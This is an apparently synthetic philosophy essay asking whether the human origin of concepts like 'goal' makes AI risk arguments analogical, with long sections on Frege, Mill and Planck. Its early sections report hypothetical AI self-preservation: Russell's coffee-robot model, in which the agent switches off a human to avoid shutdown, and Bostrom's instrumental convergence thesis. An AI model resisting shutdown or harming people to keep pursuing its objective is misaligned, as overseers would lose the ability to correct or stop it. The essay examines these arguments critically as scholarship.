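# Agency concepts drawn from human behavior: does their origin make arguments about AI analogical?

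## Origin, application conditions and argument by analogy

Agency concepts, such as goal, plan, preference and intention, are the concepts people use to describe and predict what someone will do. Children learn them by watching and talking to other people, and adults also apply them to animals, companies and software. They also appear in arguments about AI systems that nobody has built yet. One well-known argument is that a capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Critics reply that this is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human features to something without adequate evidence that it has them. The dispute is over whether the human origin of a concept like "goal" makes such an argument an analogy with humans, or whether the origin matters only where the argument still relies on an unstated assumption that the system has a humanlike feature.

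### The exchange between LeCun and Russell

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don’t Fear the Terminator* on a Scientific American blog. They argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Among primates the two went together, because intelligence helped individuals gain rank and reproduce. Natural selection also gave even the simplest organisms an instinct to survive. AI systems have no such history, so on this view they can be intelligent without caring whether they continue to exist. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, suggest that "biomorphism" may be a better name for the mistake than "anthropomorphism", since these drives belong to evolved creatures and not only to humans.

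LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where several well-known researchers argued about it; a forum post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the thread. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, answered with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model that specifies a system's possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. Russell's agent gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though Russell put no hatred, wish for power or survival instinct into the model.

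LeCun replied that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no more reason to preserve itself and anyone can turn it off. He added that designers would have to be very stupid to leave out safeguard terms or a way to add new ones later, that physics limits every machine, and that a second machine built only to stop the rogue one would win. All but the first of these points are about what engineers would build and how they would defend themselves. If correct, they show that no one need end up in a situation where Russell's inference applies, but they don't refute the inference itself.

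Zador's objection came closer to the charge of anthropomorphism. He doubted that switching off the human was the optimal solution. Russell answered that it was optimal in the model as he had defined it. Zador then compared the killer coffee robot to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is a valid solution but an odd one to pick. He said humans think of killing first because it is one of the solutions they default to. LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals (aims that serve some further aim) drive behavior much more weakly than hardwired objectives. His evidence was the absence of domination among orangutans, so his own argument was an inference from evolved animals to machines.

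Alex Turner, who has proved theorems about when power-seeking is optimal, later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that nobody in the thread had identified the right question. Turner thought they should have fixed an environment and a range of objectives the agent might have, and then debated how likely it is that power-seeking is optimal or that training produces it. Turner has a point, because Russell's model establishes what follows for an agent of a certain kind but is no evidence that a given AI system is an agent of that kind.

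### Concepts and their application conditions

A concept is a way of sorting things into those that fall under it and those that do not. Its application conditions are what must be true of a thing for the concept to apply to it. Abstraction is dropping some features of the examples from which people learned the concept, so that it can cover things without those features.

People presumably learned the concept of a wing, for example, from birds, whose wings have bones and feathers. An engineer who applies it to an aeroplane drops those features and keeps roughly one condition, that a wing is a surface that produces lift as it moves through air. From this condition and some physics, the engineer can show that the wing will stall if it meets the air at too steep an angle, without mentioning birds. Someone who concluded that the aeroplane would moult would be reasoning from birds, because nothing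 about producing lift implies moulting.

"Goal" may work in the same way as "number" and "force" arguably do, but that depends on which conditions a speaker has in mind. One speaker may say that a system has a goal if it selects actions by whether they bring about some outcome. Another may also expect the system to mind failing and to return to the task after an interruption. A listener who learned the word as applied to people will tend to assume the fuller set of conditions without noticing.

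### When the origin of an idea counts against it

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim or concept by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, retells the usual example. Hitler disliked smoking and paid for research into the hazards of tobacco, and the German term for passive smoking dates from Nazi Germany, where researchers found that smoke harms bystanders. When Western countries considered smoking bans much later, the tobacco industry drew attention to this history, which is real but has no bearing on whether smoke harms bystanders.

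The charge of fallacy rests on a distinction between discovering an idea and justifying it. Ward (2010) recounts in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* that philosophers have widely accepted this distinction since at least Hans Reichenbach's *Experience and Prediction* (1938), and have traditionally treated the genetic fallacy as a confusion of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from pharmacology that illustrates the distinction. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds structurally similar to morphine when he noticed that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed by analogy that it might also relieve pain, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally humans showed that it did. The similarity to morphine led Schaumann to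 investigate meperidine, but the tests are the reason to believe the result, and they would be just as good a reason if he had picked the compound at random.

The separation is not always so clean. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, so they searched the lines in atomic spectra for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator. Quantum theory later explained the spectra in an entirely different way. The analogy had influenced what the physicists looked for, whether or not anyone offered it as a reason. A concept learned from people could also influence what researchers look for in AI.

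A belief's origin can also be evidence of how reliable the belief is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in *The Genetic Fallacy* that people trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because they know how the program searches for moves, even though they cannot check the whole search. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, identifies a form of argument that goes from the best explanation of why people hold a belief to the belief's likely truth. A critic can attack such an argument by offering a better explanation of why people hold the belief.

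Probability makes the rule exact. Let H be a hypothesis and B the fact that people believe H. Then B supports H only if P(B | H) is greater than P(B | not-H), that is, only if people would be less likely to hold the belief were it false. If the source would have produced the belief either way, the two probabilities are equal and B leaves the probability of H where it was. So when a belief has no support except an unreliable source, learning about the source weakens it. (It does not show that the belief is false.)

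This is why the argument from natural selection is fair against some opponents and not others. Suppose someone expects AI systems to try to preserve themselves only because intelligent beings in films and in history have done so. Zador and LeCun explain why people would expect this whether or not it was true of machines. If they are right, the expectation is not evidence about machines. This objection does not apply to Russell's coffee model, because anyone can check the calculation without relying on anybody's instincts.

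Concepts need separate treatment from beliefs because a concept is not true or false. Queloz (2023) argues in *Debunking Concepts* that one can discredit a concept without discrediting any particular belief, and a belief without discrediting the concepts in it. Showing that "goal" came from watching people therefore does not by itself refute any sentence that contains the word. But this history can suggest where to look for human-specific conditions that speakers have left in the concept.

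### Arguments from analogy

An argument from analogy is an inference that one thing has a property because a similar thing has it. The familiar thing is the source and the other is the target. Following the economist John Maynard Keynes, philosophers call the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that nobody has yet compared with the target, and the inferred property is one of them.

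The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such arguments out in two columns in 1966. For shutdown they might look like this:

| | Humans (source) | Advanced AI system (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | make plans, solve new problems | makes plans, solves new problems |
| Known differences | product of natural selection; no copies or restarts | product of engineering and training; copies and restarts possible |
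| Not yet compared | return to many of their aims after an interruption | unknown |
| Inferred similarity | resist death | may resist shutdown |

Hesse called the relations across a row horizontal and those within a column vertical. She held that a good argument by analogy must meet three conditions: the two sides share observable similarities, the vertical relations in the source are causal, and the known differences include no property essential to those causal relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges all three too strict as they stand. Benjamin Franklin, for instance, reasoned well from twelve similarities between lightning and laboratory electricity to a thirteenth, although no causal link among them was known. Still, the vertical relations matter more than the number of similarities, because many similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion.

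Zador and LeCun object that natural selection causes the resistance to death in the left-hand column and is missing from the right. If that is the whole cause, the analogy fails Hesse's condition on essential differences. A defender could answer that people also resist death because it would cut short their plans, and that an AI system would have plans too. This is a better argument, but it is no longer entirely an analogy.

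Let P stand for "has plans that shutdown or death would cut short" and Q for "resists shutdown or death". If the defender is willing to assert that everything with P has Q, in symbols ∀x(P(x) → Q(x)), and the AI system has P, it follows that the system has Q. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that once the generalization is in place, the source of the analogy (here, humans) is irrelevant. The argument then depends on the reasons for accepting the generalization and on whether the system really has P.

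### Instrumental convergence

The generalization AI researchers usually have in mind is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that there are several instrumental values whose attainment would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

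Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends into the future will, in many scenarios, have a reason to preserve itself, because it can do more for that goal later if it still exists. This is more guarded than Russell's claim, made to Vanity Fair, that a machine would have a reason to preserve itself given "any goal whatsoever". Bostrom considers only goals about the future, and he says that agents with such goals would care about survival "to some degree" and under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also notes that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy.

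Bostrom was alert to the charge of anthropomorphism. People often seem to value survival for its own sake, he wrote, but an artificial agent need not. He also questioned the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's use of "drive" for these tendencies, because the word suggests an urge that one feels and sometimes resists. We wouldn't normally say that a typical adult has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one helps with many other aims.

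The thesis contains a gap all the same. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides it into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The step from one to the other needs its own argument, since an agent can have several goals at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. (The human example is fair here. A claim about agents in general covers human agents, so a human case can count against it without any analogy.)

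### The shutdown argument in three forms

The conclusion that an advanced AI system would resist shutdown can rest on quite different support. As an argument from analogy, it runs:

1. Humans and advanced AI systems both reason and make plans.
2. Humans resist death.
3. So advanced AI systems would probably resist shutdown.

The evidence here is human behavior, and the objection from natural selection applies to it directly.

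The alternative is an argument from a general claim, an inference that a thing has a property because it meets conditions from which the property follows, whatever else it resembles:

1. The system chooses whichever available plan it estimates to have the best chance of achieving its objective.
2. It estimates that shutdown would lower that chance.
3. So if two plans differ only in that one of them makes shutdown less likely, the system chooses that one.

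Neither premise mentions humans. Russell's quip that a machine "can’t fetch the coffee if it’s dead" uses a word for living things, but "switched off" would work as well. One can accept the argument and still doubt that any real system satisfies its premises. LeCun raised such a doubt in 2019, writing that the AI systems of the day were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective.

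The version people meet in conversation is often shorter:

1. An advanced AI system would have goals.
2. Anything with goals wants to survive in order to achieve them.
3. So an advanced AI system would resist shutdown.

The word "goal" may change its meaning between the premises of this argument, even though it looks like an argument from a general claim. The evidence for the first premise is typically that the system plans and carries out the steps of a task. The second premise needs a persistent goal, one that gives weight to outcomes after the present task or after an interruption. A system that books a flight on request might choose its steps very well and give no weight to what happens if it is stopped halfway. Russell's agent is different because he specified the rewards so that the robot loses the reward for the coffee if it is switched off.

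The argument therefore needs a further premise, that whatever plans well towards an outcome also gives weight to that outcome after an interruption. This is mostly true of people. Someone called away from a half-written letter usually means to come back and finish it. Planning and persistence form a trait cluster, a set of properties that occur together in humans and share one name but could occur separately. If the only ground for the further premise is that people are like this, the argument contains a hidden analogy, a step that looks general but is supported only by the human case. Aristotle described similar reasoning, in which a speaker generalizes from one case and then deduces a conclusion about another. In the shutdown argument, the generalization is implicit in the meaning of "goal".

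A hidden analogy may still lead to a true conclusion, and evidence about how AI systems are built or behave could replace the human support for the missing premise. The difficulty is to tell when an argument contains one, and there are three positions on what the human origin of agency concepts has to do with it:

- Origin is irrelevant: if an AI system meets the application conditions of "goal", arguments about its goals are no more analogies with humans than arithmetic is an analogy with counting on fingers.
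- Words for agency still require a human pattern: the application conditions of "goal" include humanlike features that abstraction has not removed, so any argument that ascribes goals to an AI system depends on its resemblance to people.
- It depends on which human features remain: an argument about AI is analogical at exactly those steps that need a humanlike feature for which the only evidence is how humans are.

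## The view that origin is irrelevant: number and force

People learned to count with fingers and pebbles, and they first knew force as the effort of pushing and lifting. But an astronomer who calculates the gravitational force between two galaxies is not drawing an analogy with muscles. Those who think the human origin of agency concepts is irrelevant expect that "goal" can likewise apply to AI without an analogy to humans. The strength of this comparison depends on how the concepts of number and force changed between their origin and their present use.

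### Mill's pebbles

The philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the origin of number about as large a role as it could have. Three pebbles in one heap look different from the same pebbles laid out as a pair and a single one, but people know from early and constant experience that they can turn either arrangement into the other. Mill held that "three is two and one" states this fact. He thought the sentence contains an observation, even though it looks like a definition, and that the calculations that follow depend on that observation. As support, he pointed to good teachers of his day, who taught arithmetic by letting children move balls around.

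Mill wrote that every number is a number of something, but that the something can be anything, including sounds and beats of the pulse. So on his account arithmetic is a very wide generalization from experience, not an analogy with pebbles. But the experience that gave people the concept of number also justifies the theorems. If Mill is right, someone who applies arithmetic to a new sort of thing relies on that thing being like the things people have already counted.

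### Frege's objections

The mathematician Gottlob Frege, in *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884, translated as *The Foundations of Arithmetic*), found problems in almost every part of this account. If the definition of each number asserts an observed fact, there should be such a fact for 0, but nobody has ever seen or touched zero pebbles. If Mill replied that zero is a mere figure of speech, calculations with zero would be a game with empty signs, and it would be surprising that they produced anything sensible.

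Large numbers are just as hard for Mill's view to explain, because nobody has observed the fact that supposedly underlies 777,864. On his view, Frege wrote, nobody could assert that 1,000,000 = 999,999 + 1 without having seen a collection split in exactly that way. A defender of Mill might say that people need observation only for numbers up to 10 or so and construct the rest from these. Frege replied that if one may define 11 as 10 + 1 without having seen such a collection, one may define 2 as 1 + 1 in the same way.

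Mill could still appeal to a general law, inferred from small collections, that also covers large ones. Frege thought that nobody could state such a law. "There are large collections that come apart" does not guarantee that a collection of a million things exists, let alone determine how it divides. A follower of Mill might try "to any collection one can add another thing", but this is false if the universe contains only finitely many things, whereas arithmetic has no last number.

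Frege also pointed to things that never lie in heaps, such as the strokes of a clock, tastes, and ways of solving an equation. One can count the blind people in Germany without gathering them in one place, and one can count events thousands of years apart or the proofs of a theorem. Frege thought it would be astonishing if a property drawn from physical things kept its meaning when applied to events and concepts, since nobody speaks of a blue idea or a salty concept. Mill had allowed for counting sounds, so these examples would not have surprised him. But he explained number statements by the impressions that objects make on the senses when someone rearranges them, and this explanation gives no meaning to "the theorem has two proofs".

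A further objection is that Mill confused theorems with their applications. If someone pours two measures of one liquid into five of another, the result may not be seven measures, because some liquids change volume when they mix. This shows that one cannot predict the volume of these liquids by adding, not that 5 + 2 = 7 is false. Mill also suggested that 1 = 1 could be false, since one pound weight never weighs exactly as much as another. Frege answered that the equation is not about weights.

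All these objections rest on Frege's warning not to mistake a description of how an idea arises for a definition, or an account of how people become aware of a proposition for a proof of it. This applies the point about the genetic fallacy to definitions. One of his targets, Stricker, had traced ideas of number to muscle sensations. Frege said that an arithmetic founded on such sensations would be full of feeling and as blurred as its foundation. He also denied that a concept is purest near its source. He compared looking for the nature of number in children's early ideas of it to trying to learn about America by imagining oneself as Columbus, catching a first doubtful glimpse of what he took for India.

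Frege granted that people could not have learned any arithmetic without observing things. But he added that Baron Münchhausen's tall tales are empirical in the same sense, because whoever invented them must have observed a good deal, and those observations do not make the tales true.

### Why dropping features is not enough

Frege denied that people get from pebbles to numbers by abstraction, ignoring color, weight and shape until only the number is left. Grossmann, in *The Fourth Way*, explains the objection with the philosopher Edmund Husserl's example of a collection made up of the color red, the moon and Napoleon. Ignoring everything that distinguishes the moon from the other two leaves only the bare notion of "something". Doing the same for Napoleon and for red gives the same notion again, so there is one notion where there should be three. Stopping earlier, while the three still differ,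 leaves "something and something else and something else again", but the units that make up a number have to be alike.

Frege could not get a concept of number by imagining a heap of objects and removing its details. He needed a positive condition that settles when two numbers are the same. Similarly, removing feelings, a body and an evolutionary history from the idea of a person wanting something may not leave a usable concept of a goal.

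### Hume's Principle

Frege began by asking what a number belongs to. If you hand someone a pack of cards and ask for the number of "this", they can't tell whether you mean cards, complete packs or points in a game until you supply a concept, such as "card in this pack". Every question about number therefore has the form "how many Fs are there?", where F is a concept.

The next step was to say when the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs. Philosophers call Frege's answer Hume's Principle, because he credited the idea to David Hume:

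#F = #G if and only if F ≈ G

Here #F stands for the number of Fs, and F ≈ G means that the Fs and the Gs correspond one to one. More exactly, it means that there is a relation R such that:

1. each F bears R to exactly one G, and
2. for each G, exactly one F bears R to it.

A definition of number can use the words "exactly one" without being circular, because they can be defined using identity and no numbers. "x bears R to exactly one G" means that x bears R to some G, y, and that any G to which x bears R is identical with y. In symbols, this is ∃y(Gy ∧ Rxy ∧ ∀z((Gz ∧ Rxz) → z = y)).

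Frege's own illustration is a waiter laying a table. Let F be "knife on this table", G be "plate on this table" and R be "lies immediately to the right of". If the waiter puts one knife to the right of each plate and lays no other knives, each knife lies to the right of exactly one plate, and each plate has exactly one knife to its right. Both conditions hold, so there are as many knives as plates. The waiter need not have counted either and may have no idea whether there are twelve or thirteen. If someone now takes a knife away, condition 2 fails for this relation. (To conclude that the numbers differ, one also has to know that no other relation would do, which is true for any finite table.)

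Suppose a clock strikes three and a textbook contains three proofs of Pythagoras' theorem. Nothing lies to the right of a proof, but there is a relation that holds only between the first stroke and the first proof, the second stroke and the second proof, and the third stroke and the third proof. This relation meets both conditions, so there are as many strokes as proofs. That would be true even if nobody had heard the clock or thought of pairing strokes with proofs.

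In English we usually say that the Fs and Gs "can be paired", which suggests that someone has the ability to pair them. The formal condition requires only that a suitable relation exists, and no proof relies on anyone doing the pairing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic*, Frege's logic implies that there is a relation for every condition on pairs of objects that can be written in it.

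Frege also found a way to define the numbers without relying on physical objects such as pebbles. Zero is the number that belongs to the concept "not identical with itself", since nothing falls under that concept. One is the number that belongs to "identical with 0", two belongs to "identical with 0 or with 1", and so on. Each new number is the number of numbers already defined, so the series never runs out, however few physical objects exist.

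People choose which concept to count under, but Frege argued that this does not make the number itself a matter of choice. People decide which part of the world's water to call the North Sea, but once they have decided, its area does not depend on what they think. Likewise, the number of cards stays the same whether a player chooses to count cards or packs.

### Russell's paradox and what survives

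Hume's Principle determines when two numbers are the same, but not whether an arbitrary object, such as Julius Caesar, is a number. Frege therefore defined numbers using extensions. The extension of a concept is roughly the set of things that fall under it. In a later work, he adopted an axiom called Basic Law V. Applied to concepts, it means that two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both.

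Bertrand Russell found that the axiom leads to a contradiction. The axiom implies that every concept has an extension, including the concept "extension that is not a member of itself". The extension of that concept is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a system that contains one cannot serve as a foundation.

The damage to arithmetic was smaller than it looked. Frege had used Basic Law V to derive Hume's Principle, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that his proofs after that step do not essentially need the law. Hume's Principle is consistent, and adding it to second-order logic, which allows general statements about concepts as well as objects, is enough to prove the Dedekind–Peano axioms, the standard basis for the arithmetic of the natural numbers. Philosophers call this result Frege's Theorem. It leaves open whether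 arithmetic is part of logic, as Frege believed, because philosophers dispute whether Hume's Principle itself belongs to logic. The principle does not refer to people, whether or not it belongs to logic.

The episode also shows that a definition can be free of human elements and still be bad. Frege had warned in 1884 that if mathematicians trust a definition only because it has not yet led to a contradiction, it may still lead to one and bring down everything built on it.

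### Planck on force and temperature

Frege had noticed the same kind of change in the concept of quantity. In a passage in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*, he recalls an older picture of quantity as something that fills a space. That picture was hard to apply to negative quantities and impossible to apply to imaginary ones. The concept kept only some general properties of addition, and had "gradually freed itself from intuition".

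The physicist Max Planck described a similar history for his own subject in lectures he gave at Columbia University in 1909, published in English as *Eight Lectures on Theoretical Physics* (1915). Physicists at first divided their field according to the human senses, with optics for the eye, acoustics for the ear and the theory of heat for the sensation of warmth. The idea of force came from the muscular sense. "Force" originally meant bodily force, because human hands swung the first axes and hammers, and people or animals worked the first levers and screws.

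By 1909 the definitions no longer mentioned these sensations. Physicists defined a color by its wavelength and a tone by its rate of vibration. They defined temperature by the change in volume of a substance in a thermometer, or by a scale based on the second law of thermodynamics. In a cold room a metal rail feels colder than a wooden one because metal draws heat from the hand faster, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. Anyone who defined temperature by felt heat would have to say that the rails differ in temperature.

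Physics separated force from effort in a similar way. In Newtonian mechanics, the net force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration. A person holding up a suitcase gets tired and a table does not, but both exert the same upward force on it. Planck still thought it essential to tell students of mechanics, at least in the introduction, where the idea of force came from, but he left that origin out of the definition.

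The new definitions also changed how physicists classified phenomena. Planck noted that nearly all the textbooks of his day had moved radiant heat from the theory of heat to optics. The sensation of warmth had led physicists to group phenomena that turned out not to belong together, much as one word may group traits that occur together in humans.

Planck accepted that physicists still need their senses, because all physics depends on measurement, and people make measurements by looking, listening and feeling. Physicists use their senses to find out what the temperature is, for example when they read a thermometer, but the application conditions of "temperature" no longer involve the senses.

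### Mach's view and Planck's reply

Planck was also arguing against the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, whom he had criticized by name in a lecture at Leiden the year before. Mach held that sensations are the basic elements of the world and that a scientific theory is an economical way of ordering them. At Columbia, Planck called this position positivism and described it fairly generously. On this view, he said, a tree is a complex of perceptions: we see it, hear its branches rustle, smell it, and feel pain if we knock our heads against it. Without these perceptions, nothing remains to measure. Physicists, on this view, fit their ideas to their sensations as economically as they can because doing so helps people in the struggle for existence.

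Planck conceded that this view is clear and can never lead to a contradiction, but he replied that it had never contributed to any advance in physics and that it makes the agreement of physicists hard to understand. If physics is about sensations, then strictly speaking each physicist has a private physics, since nobody experiences another person's sensations. Even the belief that other living beings have sensations is then only "a very probable, though arbitrary, conclusion from analogy". Two physicists would accept the same system only by a happy accident. Planck thought that the whole development of physics had gone the other way, toward a single system for all physicists. In a text in *The Mach-Planck Polemics* (1992), he admits that this picture of the world has disadvantages but says its unity outweighs them.

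He included even the inhabitants of Mars. They probably do not have eyes and ears like ours, he said, but most physicists would think it self-evident that sufficiently intelligent Martians would recognize the law of gravitation and the principle of energy. His evidence for this was weak. He noted that physicists in the United States and Germany have the same physics, but Americans and Germans also have the same sense organs, so their agreement shows only that physics does not depend on nationality. He had already given a better reason to think that physics does not depend on human senses, which is that the definitions do not mention them.

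Planck was also unfair to Mach, who had himself helped to remove muscular effort from mechanics. Mach defined the ratio of two masses by the accelerations that the bodies produce in each other, and force as mass times acceleration. So the two men could agree that a definition of force should not mention how pushing feels. They disagreed about what physics is ultimately about, but a physicist can use the definition without settling that question.

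Mach's suspicion of inherited concepts was also not as fruitless as Planck claimed. In the same lecture, Planck predicted that physicists would soon stop treating time as absolute. Albert Einstein, whose theory of relativity did this, later said that reading Hume and Mach had helped him decisively. People had found it obvious that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, and physicists had built this into their theories without noticing that it was an assumption. Asking where a concept came from and what experience supports it was one way to find the assumption.

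### Is arithmetic still metaphorical?

Number and force seem clearly to be concepts that no longer depend on their origins, but the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez denied this for mathematics in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They argued that people are born with a very limited ability to recognize small numbers of things and extend it through conceptual metaphors, which apply the structure of bodily experience to abstract matters. In one such metaphor, numbers are collections of objects, adding is putting collections together, and zero is an empty collection. In another, numbers are places along a path and adding is moving forward. Lakoff and Núñez held that these metaphors make up the content of mathematical ideas and are not just teaching aids, and that the only mathematics anyone can know is a product of human brains and bodies.

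If this is right, arithmetic is a bad example for someone defending the use of "goal" for AI. It would be a case of a successful metaphor, so it could not show that a concept can become independent of its human origin.

Mathematicians who reviewed the book were often interested in its account of how people come to understand mathematics but unconvinced by its account of what mathematics is. Some objected that mathematical statements keep their meaning whatever images people bring to them, so Fermat's Last Theorem still means what it meant when Fermat wrote it down in the seventeenth century. Others pointed out that one person may use several metaphors for the same term, so none of them can be its definition. Frege had made a similar point about images. On hearing the word "hundred", Stricker pictured the sign 100, while someone else might picture the letter C, and Frege concluded that the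 picture is as incidental to the number as the blackboard and chalk.

Lakoff and Núñez could answer that a formal definition is also made of words and symbols, which people understand only through human experience. That is true, but people also understand the sentence "The moon has almost no atmosphere" through their experience with air, and the sentence is still about the moon. How people understand a statement is a separate question from what makes it true. Someone who thinks of 7 + 5 as pushing two heaps together and someone who thinks of it as taking five steps from the seventh mark will both get 12, and neither has to mention heaps or steps in a proof.

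The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave human activity a role closer to Mill's. People first collect things by moving them to one place, he wrote, and later learn to collect them in thought, for example by running through a list of their names. Grossmann objects that these are different operations. Moving red objects to one end of a table rearranges them in space, but running through their names does not. He also argues that thinking of several things together is not adding them up. If he is right, "collecting" covers both cases only in a stretched sense, and the word would need that stretched sense before it could explain how people count proofs or events.

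Still, the images sometimes influence the mathematics. Many mathematicians of the early nineteenth century thought of a continuous curve as something one could draw with a pen, and believed it must have a definite slope except at isolated points. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a function that is continuous everywhere but has no slope at any point. The belief had come from the picture and did not follow from the definition of continuity. Without an exact definition, Weierstrass would have had nothing to test the belief against, and his critics could have said that his function was not really continuous.

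### What "goal" may lack

The defense of "goal" that cites number and force is itself an argument from analogy. The concepts of number and force came from human experience and now support conclusions about things unlike humans, so "goal" may too. By the usual standard for such arguments, it matters whether "goal" shares the features that made this possible for number and force.

One difference between number and "goal" is how far people agree about when the concept applies. Two people who disagree about whether there are as many knives as plates can settle it by pairing each knife with a plate, because they accept the same test. If they disagree about whether something has a goal, they may be disagreeing about the test itself, for example about whether only a persistent goal counts.

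One can also derive results from the agreed conditions without adding further assumptions. Frege described how to do this. One treats an observed fact as a condition rather than as the starting point of the reasoning, and so arrives at a general statement that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold. Observation is then used to check whether they hold in a particular case. The advantage, he said, is that the general statement may apply beyond the facts one started from. Arithmetic fits this description almost perfectly. Physics needs experimentally tested laws as well as definitions, but neither the laws nor the definitions mention muscles.

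Someone could treat "goal" in this way, and Stuart Russell came close with his coffee model. But many arguments about the goals of AI systems are in ordinary prose, where readers can fill in human conditions. "Force" still has this problem outside physics. Beginning students often use the physicist's word but reason from muscular effort. They deny that a table pushes up on the book lying on it because, they think, the table makes no effort and is merely in the way.

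## Definitions of goal and agent that mention no human being

Frege made the concept of number independent of physical objects such as pebbles by finding a condition, Hume's Principle, for when two numbers are the same. Researchers have also proposed definitions of purpose, agent and intelligence that mention no human being, and some are about as exact as Frege's condition. But these definitions do not agree with one another. For example, a thermostat has a purpose under one definition but is not an agent under another.

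A definition can omit the word "human" and still depend on the concept's human origin. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) collects several definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. One describes a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals", and another requires a system to act "in pursuit of its own agenda". To apply either, a reader must already know what trying, a goal and an agenda are, and people learn that from other people. A better test than the absence of the word "human" is whether someone who had never met a human being could apply the definition.

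### Purpose as correction of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives an early definition of a goal that probably meets, in part, the requirement to mention no human being. It proposes to study any object from outside, through its input (events that modify the object) and its output (changes the object produces in its surroundings). Behavior is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and it is active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behavior is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object "reaches a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event.

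Rosenblueth and colleagues gave a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as an example of a purposeful machine. If the target ship turns, a signal from the ship makes the torpedo steer to reduce the error in its course. Engineers call this negative feedback because the signal opposes the deviation that caused it. Rosenblueth and colleagues used "teleological" only for purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback.

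They denied that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but there is no final condition toward which its movement strives. People use guns for definite purposes, but one can also fire a gun at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how it works. They did call a snake's strike at a frog purposeful, although it is probably too fast for signals from the eye to correct it on the way. (Elsewhere in the paper they wrote that all purposeful behavior may be considered to need negative feedback. The snake fits this only if a signal from the frog before the strike is enough.)

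They acknowledged that the concept of purpose is based on the awareness of "voluntary activity". Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions, which follow automatically. But the definition of feedback does not include this awareness, just as the physicist's definition of force does not include muscular effort.

The paper also compares machines with people. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects swings too far one way, then further the other way, and misses its target. A patient with a damaged cerebellum makes similar swings when trying to drink a glass of water, and spills it. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The similarity was a reason to investigate that hypothesis, but the definition of purpose does not depend on whether the hypothesis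 is true.

In a footnote to *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor objected that an object standing still among moving ones would count as "behaving". He also thought it hard to say what the goal of an inanimate thing is without tacitly referring to human purposes. A torpedo that hits a ship also ends up in several pieces and a certain distance from the harbor. Anyone who knows what navies want will pick hitting the ship as the goal, but the words "may be interpreted" do not rule out the other outcomes. Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition was rather vague.

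An experimenter can resolve this difficulty by moving the ship and then the harbor buoys. If the torpedo follows the ship but not the buoys, it is tracking the ship. The experimenter doesn't need to know anything about navies to establish this.

Taylor's larger complaint was that the definition described something other than purpose. In a later reply he explained purpose in terms of desire and belief. On that kind of account, someone acts for a purpose if they want something and believe that what they are doing will help bring it about. He did not require conscious thought. A man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor would say that a torpedo corrects its course without wanting anything.

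In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to Taylor's objections to their earlier paper. They described a car pursuing a man down a road to run him over, and asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behavior if the car had mechanical sense organs and controls instead of a human driver. They also broadened the class of purposeful things to include passive ones such as a compass needle. This class probably includes the flush toilet, which *The Things We Do* uses as its first example of a feedback-control device. The toilet's valve closes as the water in the tank rises to the set level, but the water supply provides most of the energy.

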